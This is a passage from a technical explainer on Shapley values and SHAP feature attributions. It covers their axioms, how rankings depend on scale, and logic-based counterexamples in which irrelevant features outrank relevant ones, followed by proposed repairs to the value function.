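Probabilities:

φ(1) = 1/3 × 0.231 + 1/6 × 0.231 + 1/6 × 0.029 + 1/3 × 0.002 = 0.121

φ(2) = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.043 + 1/3 × 0.016 = 0.012

Feature 3 gets the remainder, 4.08 on log-odds and 0.364 on probabilities, and ranks first on both scales. Feature 2 scores higher than feature 1 on log-odds, but on probabilities feature 1 scores almost ten times as much as feature 2.

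The reason is easier to see from the gap between the two scores, which in a game with three players simplifies to:

φ(1) − φ(2) = ½ [ v(1) − v(2) ] + ½ [ v(1, 3) − v(2, 3) ]

In log-odds, feature 1 is worth 1 more than feature 2 when feature 3 is unknown and 1.5 less when it is known, so feature 2 gets the higher score. In probability, feature 1 is worth 0.231 more when feature 3 is unknown and only 0.014 less when it is known, so feature 1 gets the higher score. The second difference shrinks so much because the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1 once feature 3 is known, and further changes in log-odds hardly affect it.

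Linearity requires that when every value is multiplied by the same number, as in a change from pounds to pence, the scores change in the same proportion. Converting log-odds to probabilities is not this kind of change. The rival rule, which violates linearity, produces a ranking that doesn't depend on the scale, but only because it gives all three features equal scores on either scale. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies linearity and the other three axioms, and its ranking can depend on the scale. A classifier's scores can also depend on the numbers used to represent its classes.

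Chen and colleagues show that this also happens with a trained model. In their summary plots, the order of the important features differs between log-odds and probabilities, which they say is expected because the conversion is not linear. They recommend neither scale outright, saying that probabilities are often better for communicating findings and that log-odds are natural because the model computes them first. Linearity is a reason to use log-odds for boosted classifiers, since their trees' outputs add up to log-odds and not to a probability.

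Software can also hide a reversal. To get scores for probabilities, Chen and colleagues take the log-odds scores relative to each reference case and multiply them by a single factor so that they add up to the change in probability. In the example, the factor is 0.4975 / 6, or about 0.083, and features 1 and 2 get 0.069 and 0.090. These scores satisfy efficiency, but they keep the log-odds order and are not the Shapley values of the probability game.

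### Replacing linearity with monotonicity

The best reply to these doubts is that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming linearity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces both linearity and dummy with strong monotonicity, which Lundberg and Lee later called consistency. Strong monotonicity requires that a player's score not fall from one game to another if none of the player's marginal contributions falls. Lundberg and Lee started from this theorem, which Young published as a journal article in 1985.

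The proof uses only a weaker consequence of strong monotonicity, which game theorists call marginality. Under marginality, a player whose marginal contributions are all the same in two games gets the same score in both. The loan example shows how this can replace linearity. In a game with only the joint dividend of 0.2, symmetry and efficiency give income and debt 0.1 each. Adding income's own dividend of 0.2 leaves debt's contributions at 0 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so debt keeps its 0.1, and by efficiency income gets the remaining 0.3. Adding debt's own dividend of 0.1 then leaves income's contributions at 0.2 and 0.4, so income keeps its 0.3 and debt gets the remaining 0.2. These are the Shapley values, derived without assuming that scores add up when games are summed.

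The dummy axiom also follows. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give every player 0. A dummy in any other game has marginal contributions of 0, just like the players in that all-zero game, so it must also get 0.

Young observes that dummy and linearity together imply marginality, but that marginality is much weaker than the pair and seems "only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself". A critic who rejects linearity must also reject efficiency, symmetry or marginality. Uniqueness requires symmetry, since the fixed-order rule satisfies the other conditions. Chen and colleagues make the same mistake as Lundberg and Lee did in 2017 by omitting symmetry from their list of axioms sufficient for uniqueness.

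Marginality is a reasonable requirement for an explanation. Suppose an update to the linear credit model makes the postcode add 0.004 instead of nothing. The rival rule then divides the total among four features instead of three, so income's score falls from 0.167 to 0.126, although the model uses income exactly as before. Most readers would call that an error in the explanation.

Basteck and Huettner point out that marginality can be counterintuitive because it forbids a player's payoff to depend on anything except that player's own contributions. They are wary of requiring it when the total changes dramatically. A worker might reasonably expect a share of a colleague's success. Features have no such expectations, so the objection is weaker for feature attribution, and a reader can still find income's share of the total by dividing its score by the sum of all the scores.

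A more serious difficulty is that marginal contributions are differences, so they already depend on the scale. Suppose a model has one feature, and knowing it raises the log-odds from 0 to 1 in the old version and from 4 to 5.5 in the new one. On log-odds, the contribution grows from 1 to 1.5, so strong monotonicity forbids a lower score in the new version. On probabilities, the contribution shrinks from 0.231 to 0.014, so the same axiom forbids a higher score. Intuitively, a feature's score should not fall when the model relies on it more, but "relies on it more" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. Young's theorem also leads to the same scores, so it cannot prevent the reversal between features 1 and 2.

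### Balanced contributions and the potential

A theorem in Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) replaces linearity, dummy and symmetry. Myerson studied players who meet in groups to plan their cooperation, and assumed that each meeting should benefit all its members equally. He proved that exactly one rule satisfies this assumption, and that it is also the only rule with balanced contributions, meaning that any two players gain equally from each other's presence, as in the earlier loan example. For ordinary games in which all groups can meet, this rule is the Shapley value.

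Balanced contributions determine the scores step by step, from smaller games to larger ones. In the log-odds example, the games with two features have these scores:

| Features in the game | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | – | 1.25 | 4.25 |

When all three features are in the game, the difference between any two features' scores must equal the difference between the scores each would get if the other were removed. Feature 1's score minus feature 2's is therefore 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, and feature 3's minus feature 1's is 4.25 − 1 = 3.25. The three scores must also add up to 6, so the only possible scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.83, 1.08 and 4.08.

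In 1989, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, reached the same scores with even less. They assign each game one number P, the potential, and define a player's score as the amount by which P falls when that player leaves. Requiring these scores to add up to the total in every game determines P completely:

P(N) = [ v(N) + the sum of P(N without i) over all players i ] / n

Here N is the set of n players, and P is 0 when there are no players. In the log-odds example, P is 1 for features 1 and 2, 4 for features 1 and 3, and 4.25 for features 2 and 3. For all three features, P is (6 + 1 + 4 + 4.25) / 3 = 5.08. Feature 1 therefore gets 5.08 − 4.25 = 0.83, as before.

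These results are elegant but harder to justify as requirements for explanations. Myerson's argument is about people who can refuse to cooperate. Under balanced contributions, each of two players would lose the same amount if the other withdrew, so neither can make a stronger threat, but features can't threaten to withdraw at all. Myerson also notes that the principle compares one person's gains with another's, which is contentious for people but not for features, whose scores are all in the same units.

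In the duplicated-column example, which used a conditional value function, A and B each scored 1/2 for their product, and adding C, a copy of B, raised A's score to 2/3. C scores 0 without A, because B and C alone reveal nothing about the product, and 1/6 with A. Balanced contributions require A to gain as much from C as C gains from A, so C can have a positive score only if A's score rises too. Two partners might consider that fair, but an auditor who wants to know how much A matters has no reason to want it.

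The potential is no easier to interpret. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) presents it as just a technical tool, though one that leads to other axioms. One of these is consistency, which requires that if some players leave with their scores and the rule is reapplied to what remains, the other players' scores do not change. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies consistency and also divides equally between two players whatever they produce beyond their separate values. For explanations, assuming this equal division decides the difficult cases in advance, because it gives each feature one half in both the AND model and the OR model.

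### Protection against manipulation

Basteck and Huettner's justification suits explanations better because it concerns the people who produce them. They keep efficiency, symmetry and dummy and replace additivity with two conditions. Under the first, a group of players must not gain in total when only the group's own value falls. Under the second, reallocation-proofness, a group must not gain in total by shifting value among its members, as long as the group's value and the contributions of all outsiders stay the same. For any number of players except two, only the Shapley value satisfies all five conditions.

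In their example, a pharmaceutical company has a model that predicts a person's health from treatments, such as a medicine or a diet, and from personal characteristics, such as weight. The company wants the treatments to have a high total score. Reallocation-proofness prevents it from raising that total by redesigning the features to merely shift value from one treatment to another.

The protection ends when the shift changes what outsiders add. Suppose a company advertises through search, display and email, and credits 12 points of joint success between search and email to email alone. If this doesn't affect what display adds, the total for search and email stays the same. If it also reduces what display adds to email by 12, the total for search and email rises by 2. Basteck and Huettner prove that, except with two players, the only efficient and symmetric rule that resists this second kind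 of manipulation divides the total equally among the players in every game.

Their conditions also compare only games with the same players, so a company can still lower the score for sex by adding proxies to the data. The conditions do not cover a change of scale either, which alters the contributions of every feature at once. A company that would rather show feature 1 above feature 2 can report probabilities instead of log-odds.

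## Logic-based counterexamples: irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones

A company that can choose between log-odds and probabilities can also choose which feature ranks first, and the axioms do not determine which ranking is right. Some computer scientists therefore judge rankings by a standard from logic rather than game theory. They work out which features are ever needed to guarantee a prediction or to change it, then compare the result with exact SHAP scores. Since 2023, Huang, Marques-Silva and their co-authors have constructed models in which a feature that is never needed outranks one that determines the prediction by itself.

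### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The logical approach explains a prediction with sets of features instead of scores. With f for the model and x for the actual input, it starts from two definitions:

A guarantees the prediction: f(z) = f(x) for every input z that equals x on A

C can change the prediction: f(z) ≠ f(x) for some input z that equals x outside C

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and a contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter it. In both cases, no smaller subset of the set is enough.

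The beetle grows long wings at the right temperature if it has at least one of two mutations. If it has both at that temperature, there are two abductive explanations, since the temperature and either mutation together guarantee long wings. There are also two contrastive explanations, since changing the temperature alone or removing both mutations would prevent long wings.

Here, as in general, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If a set of fixed features shares none with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation are free to change, so the prediction can change too. A set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation leaves none of them entirely free, so it guarantees the prediction. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, called minimal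 hitting sets. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

The same features therefore occur in both kinds of explanation. If a feature belongs to an abductive explanation, dropping it breaks the guarantee, so some contrastive explanation must share only that feature with the abductive one. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, necessary if it occurs in all of them, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. For the beetle, all three features are relevant, but only the temperature is necessary.

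Irrelevance is a demanding condition, because any set of features that guarantees the prediction must still guarantee it without the irrelevant feature. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also connects irrelevance to adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's prediction. If no smaller set of the same changes would be enough to change the prediction, none of the altered features is irrelevant.

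An irrelevant feature isn't necessarily a dummy, because it can still affect the model's output for other inputs and so change the averages that make up v. The dummy axiom then doesn't require its score to be zero. A feature can also be relevant even if changing it alone would make no difference. In the OR model at (1, 1), changing either feature alone doesn't change the output, but both are relevant because each one's value is enough to guarantee the output.

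### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

The simplest counterexample is a regression tree, a model that asks a series of questions about the features and then outputs a number. Létoffé and colleagues describe one with two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). If x₁ is fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. Fixing x₂ at 1 does not guarantee this, because the output would be 3/2 if x₁ were 0. The only abductive explanation is therefore x₁ by itself, and x₂ is irrelevant.

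For the SHAP scores, all four inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so the conditional and interventional value functions agree, and correlation between features cannot be to blame for the result. The averages are:

v(none) = (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4

v(x₁) = (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

v(x₂) = (3/2 + 1) / 2 = 5/4

v(both) = 1

The scores follow from the two joining orders:

φ(1) = ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 0

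φ(2) = ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4

Here x₁ is 1, which settles the output, yet x₁ scores 0 and the irrelevant x₂ gets the whole difference between the output and the average. The effects of x₁ cancel because it raises the expected output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second. x₂ gets its score because the Shapley value also counts the order in which x₂ joins while x₁ is still unknown. In that order, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the average, but only because x₂ would have mattered if x₁ had been 0.

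The 2023 refutation paper gives formulas for all models of this shape. If the output is a when x₁ is 1, b for the input (0, 1) and c for the input (0, 0), the scores at (1, 1) are:

φ(1) = (4a − 3b − c) / 8

φ(2) = (b − c) / 8

x₁ scores exactly 0 only if a equals (3b + c) / 4, which would be a coincidence in a trained model. The reversed ranking is much less fragile, because in the tree above x₂ has the larger absolute score whenever a lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If a were 1.1, for example, x₁ would score 0.05 and x₂ would still score 0.25.

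The gap can also be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) replaces −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. The score for x₁ is then 0 and the score for x₂ is α, for any nonzero α.

### Five kinds of failure

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, listed four ways in which scores can conflict with relevance, and their later papers add a fifth:

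- I1: an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.
- I2: an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one.
- I3: a relevant feature has a score of zero.
- I4: for the same prediction, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one has a score of zero.
- I5: an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all.

The regression tree has all five, but its output values were chosen for the purpose. Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, leave much less room for such choices. Huang and Marques-Silva give these examples:

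| Failure | The output is 1 if | Input | Output | Irrelevant | Scores in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | x₁ = 1 and at least one of x₂ and x₃ is 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | x₂, x₃ | −0.417, −0.042, 0.083 |
| I3 | x₃ = 0 and x₁ = 1, or x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | None | 0.125, 0.375, 0 |
| I4 | x₃ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ = 1, or x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 and x₁ = 1, or x₃ = x₄ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | x₃ | −0.125, −0.333, 0.083, 0 |
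| I5 | x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | x₄ | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 |

I2 needs no row of its own, since it occurs whenever I4 or I5 does.

The I1 row uses the beetle function, applied to a beetle that lives at the wrong temperature and has only the second mutation. The temperature alone guarantees short wings, so both mutations are irrelevant, yet both have nonzero scores. This is the mildest of the failures because the temperature still has by far the largest absolute score.

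In the I3 row, x₃ determines whether the model outputs x₁ or x₂. Since both are 1, changing x₃ alone has no effect. But x₃ is relevant, because x₂ and x₃ together guarantee the output and neither does so alone. Adding x₃ lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2 when only x₁ is known, and raises it from 3/4 to 1 when only x₂ is known. These changes cancel, and adding x₃ changes nothing in the other orders, so its score is 0.

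### An irrelevant feature in first place

In the I5 example, the top-ranked feature, x₄, is the only irrelevant one. The output is 1 only if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) none of those three is 0, so the output is 0 whatever the value of x₄.

Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output, whatever x₄ is. No other minimal set of features does, because if any of those three is free, setting it to 0 while the rest stay at 1 changes the output to 1. Each of the three is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, and x₄ is irrelevant.

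By symmetry, the expected output depends only on how many of the first three features are known and on whether x₄ is known:

| Known among x₁, x₂ and x₃ | v without x₄ | v with x₄ | Contribution of x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, three of the eight inputs with x₄ = 1 have exactly one 0 among the other features, which gives 3/8. If x₄ is unknown, it is 0 half the time, which makes the output 0, so the average halves.

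Each row has a weight of 1/4 in the Shapley formula, so x₄ scores (3/16 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 4 = 11/64, or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to the output minus the average, which is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16. The other three scores therefore add up to −3/16 − 11/64 = −23/64, and by symmetry each is −23/192, or about −0.12.

Learning that x₄ is 1 doubles the expected output while at least one of the other three features is unknown, but changes nothing once all three are known. The Shapley value gives three quarters of its weight to the cases where x₄ still seems to matter.

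Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that the signs of the scores do not justify the ranking. x₄ has a positive score and the three relevant features push the output down towards 0, but x₄ plays no role in changing the prediction either. In one of two further failures they define that involve signs, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign. This happens for at least one input in 11.65% of the Boolean functions of four features, so comparing only scores of the same sign would not remove the problem.

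### Adding a switch

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the failures occur in models with arbitrarily many features, not just in small examples. Their constructions take functions of some existing features and add a new feature that switches between them.

For I1, let g and h be two Boolean functions of the same features, where h is 1 whenever g is 1 and also for some other inputs. The model outputs g if the switch is 0 and h if it is 1. Choose an input for which the switch is 1 and both functions are 0. Any set of features that includes the switch and guarantees an output of 0 forces h to be 0. This forces g to be 0 as well, so the set guarantees the same output without the switch. The switch is therefore irrelevant.

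The switch nevertheless gets a positive score. The expected output is halfway between the averages of g and h when the switch is unknown, and equals the average of h when the switch is known to be 1. Its marginal contribution to any coalition is half the amount by which the average of h exceeds that of g, which is never negative and is positive for the empty coalition. In the beetle example, the second mutation is the switch. Without it, long wings require the right temperature and the first mutation, and with it they require only the right temperature.

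For I3, the switch chooses between two copies of one function, each with its own features. At the chosen input, both copies have the same feature values and output 1. Every coalition has a counterpart of the same size, in which the known features of the two copies are swapped. The switch's contributions to the two coalitions are equal and opposite, so they cancel and its score is 0. The switch is still relevant, because the features of the second copy guarantee the output only if the switch is fixed too.

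The construction for I4 adds two switches. If the first is 0, the model outputs 1 only if both copies do. If the first is 1, the second determines which copy's output the model returns. At an input where both switches are 1 and both copies output 0, the first switch is irrelevant but has a nonzero score, and the second is relevant but has a score of 0.

For I5, the switch turns on or off a function that is 1 only for inputs that differ from the chosen one in exactly one feature. The switch's score grows relative to the others as the number of features increases. With four features, it is about 1.4 times the absolute score of each relevant feature. With ten, it is about eight times that score, since the formula in the proof gives the switch about 0.099 and each of the nine relevant features about −0.012. The ten-feature model is extreme, however, since it outputs 1 for only 9 of its 1,024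 possible inputs.

The proofs cover every number of features from three upwards for I1, and from four upwards for I2 and I5. They cover only odd numbers from three for I3 and only even numbers from four for I4, because the constructions use two equal copies, which together have an even number of features, and add one switch for I3 or two for I4. Adding a feature that the model ignores does not change the other features' scores or relevance, so the I3 and I4 failures also occur for the numbers in between.

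### From classes to smooth functions

Irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in classifiers that are not Boolean functions, which addresses the possible objection that most machine-learning models are not Boolean. Huang and Marques-Silva's follow-up paper includes a classifier with four classes, numbered 0 to 3. It outputs class 1 whenever x₁ is 1, and otherwise chooses class 0, 2 or 3 according to x₂ and x₃. For the input (1, 0, 0), x₁ alone guarantees class 1, but its score is only −0.04, while the irrelevant features x₂ and x₃ get −0.17 and −0.29. In another classifier, from Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview, the only relevant feature scores 0 and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5.

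These examples are weaker when the classes are categories, such as types of loan, because the scores then depend on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the classes, while the relevance of each feature does not. The 2024 paper acknowledges that such examples can look artificial, and therefore considers regression models, whose outputs are real quantities.

For such outputs, Létoffé and colleagues treat two predictions as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ. The definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations then carry over unchanged.

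Their first model with continuous features has x₁ and x₂ ranging from −1/2 to 3/2. It outputs x₁ when x₁ ≥ 1/2. When x₁ < 1/2, it outputs x₂ − 2 if x₂ < 1/2 and x₂ + 1 if x₂ ≥ 1/2. At (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees an output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The expected output is 1/2 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 3/2 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. The Shapley scores are therefore 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂.

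This model's output can jump when x₁ crosses 1/2, and one might hope that smoother models behave better. A model is Lipschitz-continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Researchers value this property because it limits how much a small change in the input can affect the prediction.

The 2024 paper constructs a family of Lipschitz-continuous models with the same failure. Both features now range from 0 to 2. For α = 1/4, one can write the output as 1 + s × (x₁ − 1), where the slope s depends on the input:

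| | x₂ at most 1 | x₂ at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at most 1 | s = 1 | s = 1 + 7(x₂ − 1) |
| x₁ at least 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 − x₂ |

If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. The slopes give the same four expected outputs at (1, 1) as in the regression tree, 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so the scores are again 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂.

The failure also occurs at other inputs. At (1.01, 1), the output is 1.02, and fixing x₁ keeps the output between 1.01 and 1.02. With a tolerance of 0.1, x₂ is still irrelevant, but x₁ scores about 0.02 and x₂ about 0.25.

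The slope still changes abruptly in places, for example where x₁ passes 1. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to smooth these kinks by replacing the function in a narrow strip around each one with polynomials that match its values and as many of its derivatives as required at the edges of the strip. The polynomials keep the same average over the strip, so the expected outputs, and hence the scores, stay the same. The resulting model can be differentiated any number of times.

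Smoothness doesn't prevent these failures because it only limits how much the output differs between nearby inputs. The SHAP score for x₂ comes from averages over the whole range of x₁, including values far from the actual one. The 2026 overview therefore attributes the failures to the value function and proposes a different one.

### How often the failures occur

Huang and Marques-Silva also prove lower bounds on the number of Boolean functions with each failure. For n features, at least 2^(2^((n−1)/2)) − 2 functions have I3 when n is odd, and at least 2^(2^((n−2)/2)) − 2 have I4 when n is even. The bound for I1 is close to 2^(2^(n−1)). For I5 they prove only a trivial bound, because their construction starts from one particular function.

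These bounds grow extremely fast, but so does the total number of Boolean functions, 2^(2^n). The bound for I1 is roughly the square root of that total, and every bound shrinks towards zero as a proportion of all functions as n grows. The bounds prove that many examples exist, but the failures could still be either very rare or almost universal.

For four features, one can simply check every function. Marques-Silva and Huang report the results for all 65,534 functions that are not constant:

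| Failure | Functions in which it occurs for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| I2 | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| I3 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| I4 | 2,592 | 3.96% |
| I5 | 1,248 | 1.90% |

The bounds are very loose. With four features, the bound for I4 guarantees only 2 functions, while the true number is 2,592.

The percentages can also overstate the problem, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Of the 1,048,544 combinations of a function and an input, I2 occurs in about 10% and I5 in 0.16%. An irrelevant feature with a nonzero score is almost unavoidable, but such a feature rarely ranks first.

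Most of these functions resemble nothing that anyone would train. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Huang and Marques-Silva's first paper on the subject, which used decision trees trained on six public datasets with yes/no features. The trees were small enough for the researchers to compute exact scores and determine relevance for every possible input:

| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Most of the top features are irrelevant |
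|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 1.2% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 25.8% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

The last column covers the top two features for the datasets with six features and the top three for the others. Across all six trees, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for 995 of the 3,200 inputs, or 31%. For one input to the xd6 tree, feature 5 has the highest score, the irrelevant features 6 and 4 come next, and the other six features, all relevant, rank below them. The researchers found no instance of I3 or I4 in these trees, so no relevant feature scored exactly zero.

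Misrankings therefore also occur in functions that nobody designed to produce them. But the rate varies from 3% to 59% between trees, and six small trees are too few to predict the rate for a credit model with hundreds of features. The experiment also treats all possible inputs as equally likely, whereas in real data some combinations of values are common and others never occur.

The table describes exact scores, which users of the SHAP software rarely see. In the same experiment, the software's estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs, so the rankings that users see may place irrelevant features above relevant ones more or less often than the table indicates.

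## What the logical counterexamples show, and the proposed repairs

Anyone can recompute these misrankings, so the dispute is about what they prove. Huang and Marques-Silva hold that a feature absent from every abductive explanation cannot matter to the prediction, and that giving it any score other than zero is misleading. Such a feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction, so they invoke Occam's razor to argue that there is no reason to prefer a set of features that includes one. Changing the prediction never requires changing such a feature either.

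NeurIPS rejected their refutation paper in 2023. Later versions of the argument appeared in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* and *Communications of the ACM* in 2024.

### Evidence against a prediction

A defender of SHAP can answer that the scores correctly measure changes in the expected output. In the I5 example, learning only that x₄ is 1 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so x₄ should have a positive score. The actual output is 0 because of the other three features.

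The critics are right that x₄ plays no role in changing the prediction, but a positive score doesn't imply that it does. x₄ already has the value that favours an output of 1, so changing it could only favour an output of 0.

The example illustrates a general limit of relevance. A feature whose value only ever counts against the prediction is irrelevant, however strong its effect, because no guarantee of that prediction depends on that value.

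A more realistic case comes from a published decision tree that diagnoses a disease from nine features. Huang and Marques-Silva found that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for 151 of the tree's 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. One of these inputs describes a patient from a rural area who is over five years old and is not vomiting. The patient's age together with either of the other two facts guarantees an output of 1. Those two facts score 0.04 each, while the absence of petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin), which is irrelevant, scores −0.14.

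In other patients, petechiae alone guarantee an output of 1. Their absence here is therefore evidence against that output, but the tree still outputs 1. A doctor might well want to know this, but the abductive explanations leave it out.

This defence works less well for the regression tree, where x₁ determines the prediction but its effects cancel to a score of 0. The score of 1/4 for x₂ comes entirely from the two inputs with x₁ = 0. If those two inputs swapped outputs, x₂ would score −1/4, although the prediction at (1, 1) and the feature values that guarantee it would stay the same. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, argue that changing outputs in parts of the model with no bearing on the prediction can shift the scores arbitrarily. A defender can reply that any comparison with the average output must depend on outputs elsewhere, because the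 average does.

The counterexamples refute the common interpretation that a prediction depends on features with high SHAP scores and not on features with zero scores. They do not refute the claim that SHAP scores correctly average changes in expected output, and all four axioms hold in every example.

### Replacing the value function

The critics later moved to a similar position. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, write that the problem is not the use of Shapley values as such, and blame only the value function. They keep Shapley's formula and apply it to a different game:

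v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S at their actual values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature now contributes 1 if it completes a guarantee and 0 if it doesn't. In the regression tree, x₁ guarantees the output by itself and x₂ does not:

v(none) = 0, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 0, v(both) = 1

x₁ contributes 1 in both orders, so it scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the I5 example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all needed for the guarantee, so they score 1/3 each and x₄ scores 0.

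Létoffé and colleagues set out the properties that they think a value function for explanations should have:

- Value independence: relabelling the outputs leaves the scores unchanged, as long as no other output gets the same label as the actual one.
- Compliance with relevance: a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.
- Numerical neutrality: the function also works when the outputs are categories, such as types of loan, with no numerical values.

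The usual value function has none of these properties. Using a single baseline doesn't solve the problem either. In the cancellation game from the discussion of the dummy axiom, with a baseline of (0, 0), feature 1 scores 0 even though it guarantees the output at (1, 1).

Their replacement has all three properties. It depends only on whether an output is the same as the actual one, so renumbering the classes has no effect. For the same reason, switching from log-odds to probabilities cannot reverse a ranking, as long as only identical outputs count as the same. It complies with relevance because knowing more features cannot undo a guarantee, so the game is monotone and contributions cannot cancel.

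The new scores leave out information that SHAP scores contain. They are never negative, so the absence of petechiae would score 0. They always add up to 1, so efficiency still holds, but the total no longer shows how far the model's output is from its average.

Linearity still holds for games but no longer carries over to models. In the earlier ensemble of three decision trees, two look only at income and one only at debt. If the ensemble outputs the share of trees in favour, income has a SHAP score of 2/3 and debt 1/3. Under the new function, income scores 1 in each of its two trees and debt scores 1 in the third, so averaging the trees' scores also gives 2/3 and 1/3. But both features are needed to guarantee the ensemble's output, so each scores 1/2 for the ensemble.

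The repair doesn't solve the AND/OR problem either. In the AND model at (1, 1), only the two features together guarantee the output, while in the OR model either one does, yet each feature scores 1/2 in both models. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the Shapley values are always the same if v(S) is instead 1 whenever changing some of the features in S could alter the prediction. Changing either feature alters the output of AND, so this second game for AND is identical to the first game for OR, and the two models must get the same scores.

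### The cost of an all-or-nothing rule

The new value function gives the same value to a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction as to one that provides no information about it. In the linear credit model, income adds 0.30, debt 0.15 and years in work 0.05. Changing any of the three changes the output, so an exact guarantee requires all of them. Each therefore scores 1/3, the same defect as in the equal split that Kumar and colleagues proposed.

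For models with numerical outputs, one can treat small differences as no change, but the scores then depend on the tolerance. In the 2024 paper, the regression tree has a tolerance of 0.5, and an output counts as unchanged if it differs from the actual one by at most 0.5. This appears to be a slip. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output is either 1 or 3/2. These differ by exactly 0.5, so x₂ alone would also guarantee the prediction, and both features would score 1/2. The intended scores of 1 and 0 require a tolerance below 0.5. With a tolerance of 1.5 or more, every output counts as unchanged and both features score 0.

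Even a single exceptional input can have a large effect. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a high income unless the recorded age is 999. Income is equally likely to be high or low, and the age field accepts any whole number from 0 to 999. For a 40-year-old with a high income, income alone doesn't guarantee approval, because the age could be 999. Only the two features together guarantee approval, so age scores as much as income. No real applicant is 999 years old, but the definition counts every combination the fields accept.

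Létoffé and colleagues also define a graded version, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are fixed. Here is how the three value functions compare if all inputs are equally likely:

| Case | Usual SHAP scores | Probability of the same prediction | Guarantee of the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree: x₁, x₂ | 0, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 1, 0 |
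| I5 example: each of x₁ to x₃, then x₄ | −0.12, 0.17 | 0.12, −0.17 | 0.33, 0 |
| Approved applicant: income, age | 0.500, 0.001 | 0.500, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The graded version corrects the regression tree and handles the exceptional age sensibly, but in the I5 example it only reverses the signs, so the irrelevant feature still ranks first. The all-or-nothing version removes irrelevant features from the ranking but counts a remote exception as much as a common one.

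Using the graded version with existing software only requires replacing the model with a function that outputs 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small multi-class decision trees from their earlier work. Across all 112 possible inputs, the SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times with the original trees and never with the replacements. They acknowledge that the graded version can still fail, since the I5 example and others like it are already yes/no classifiers.

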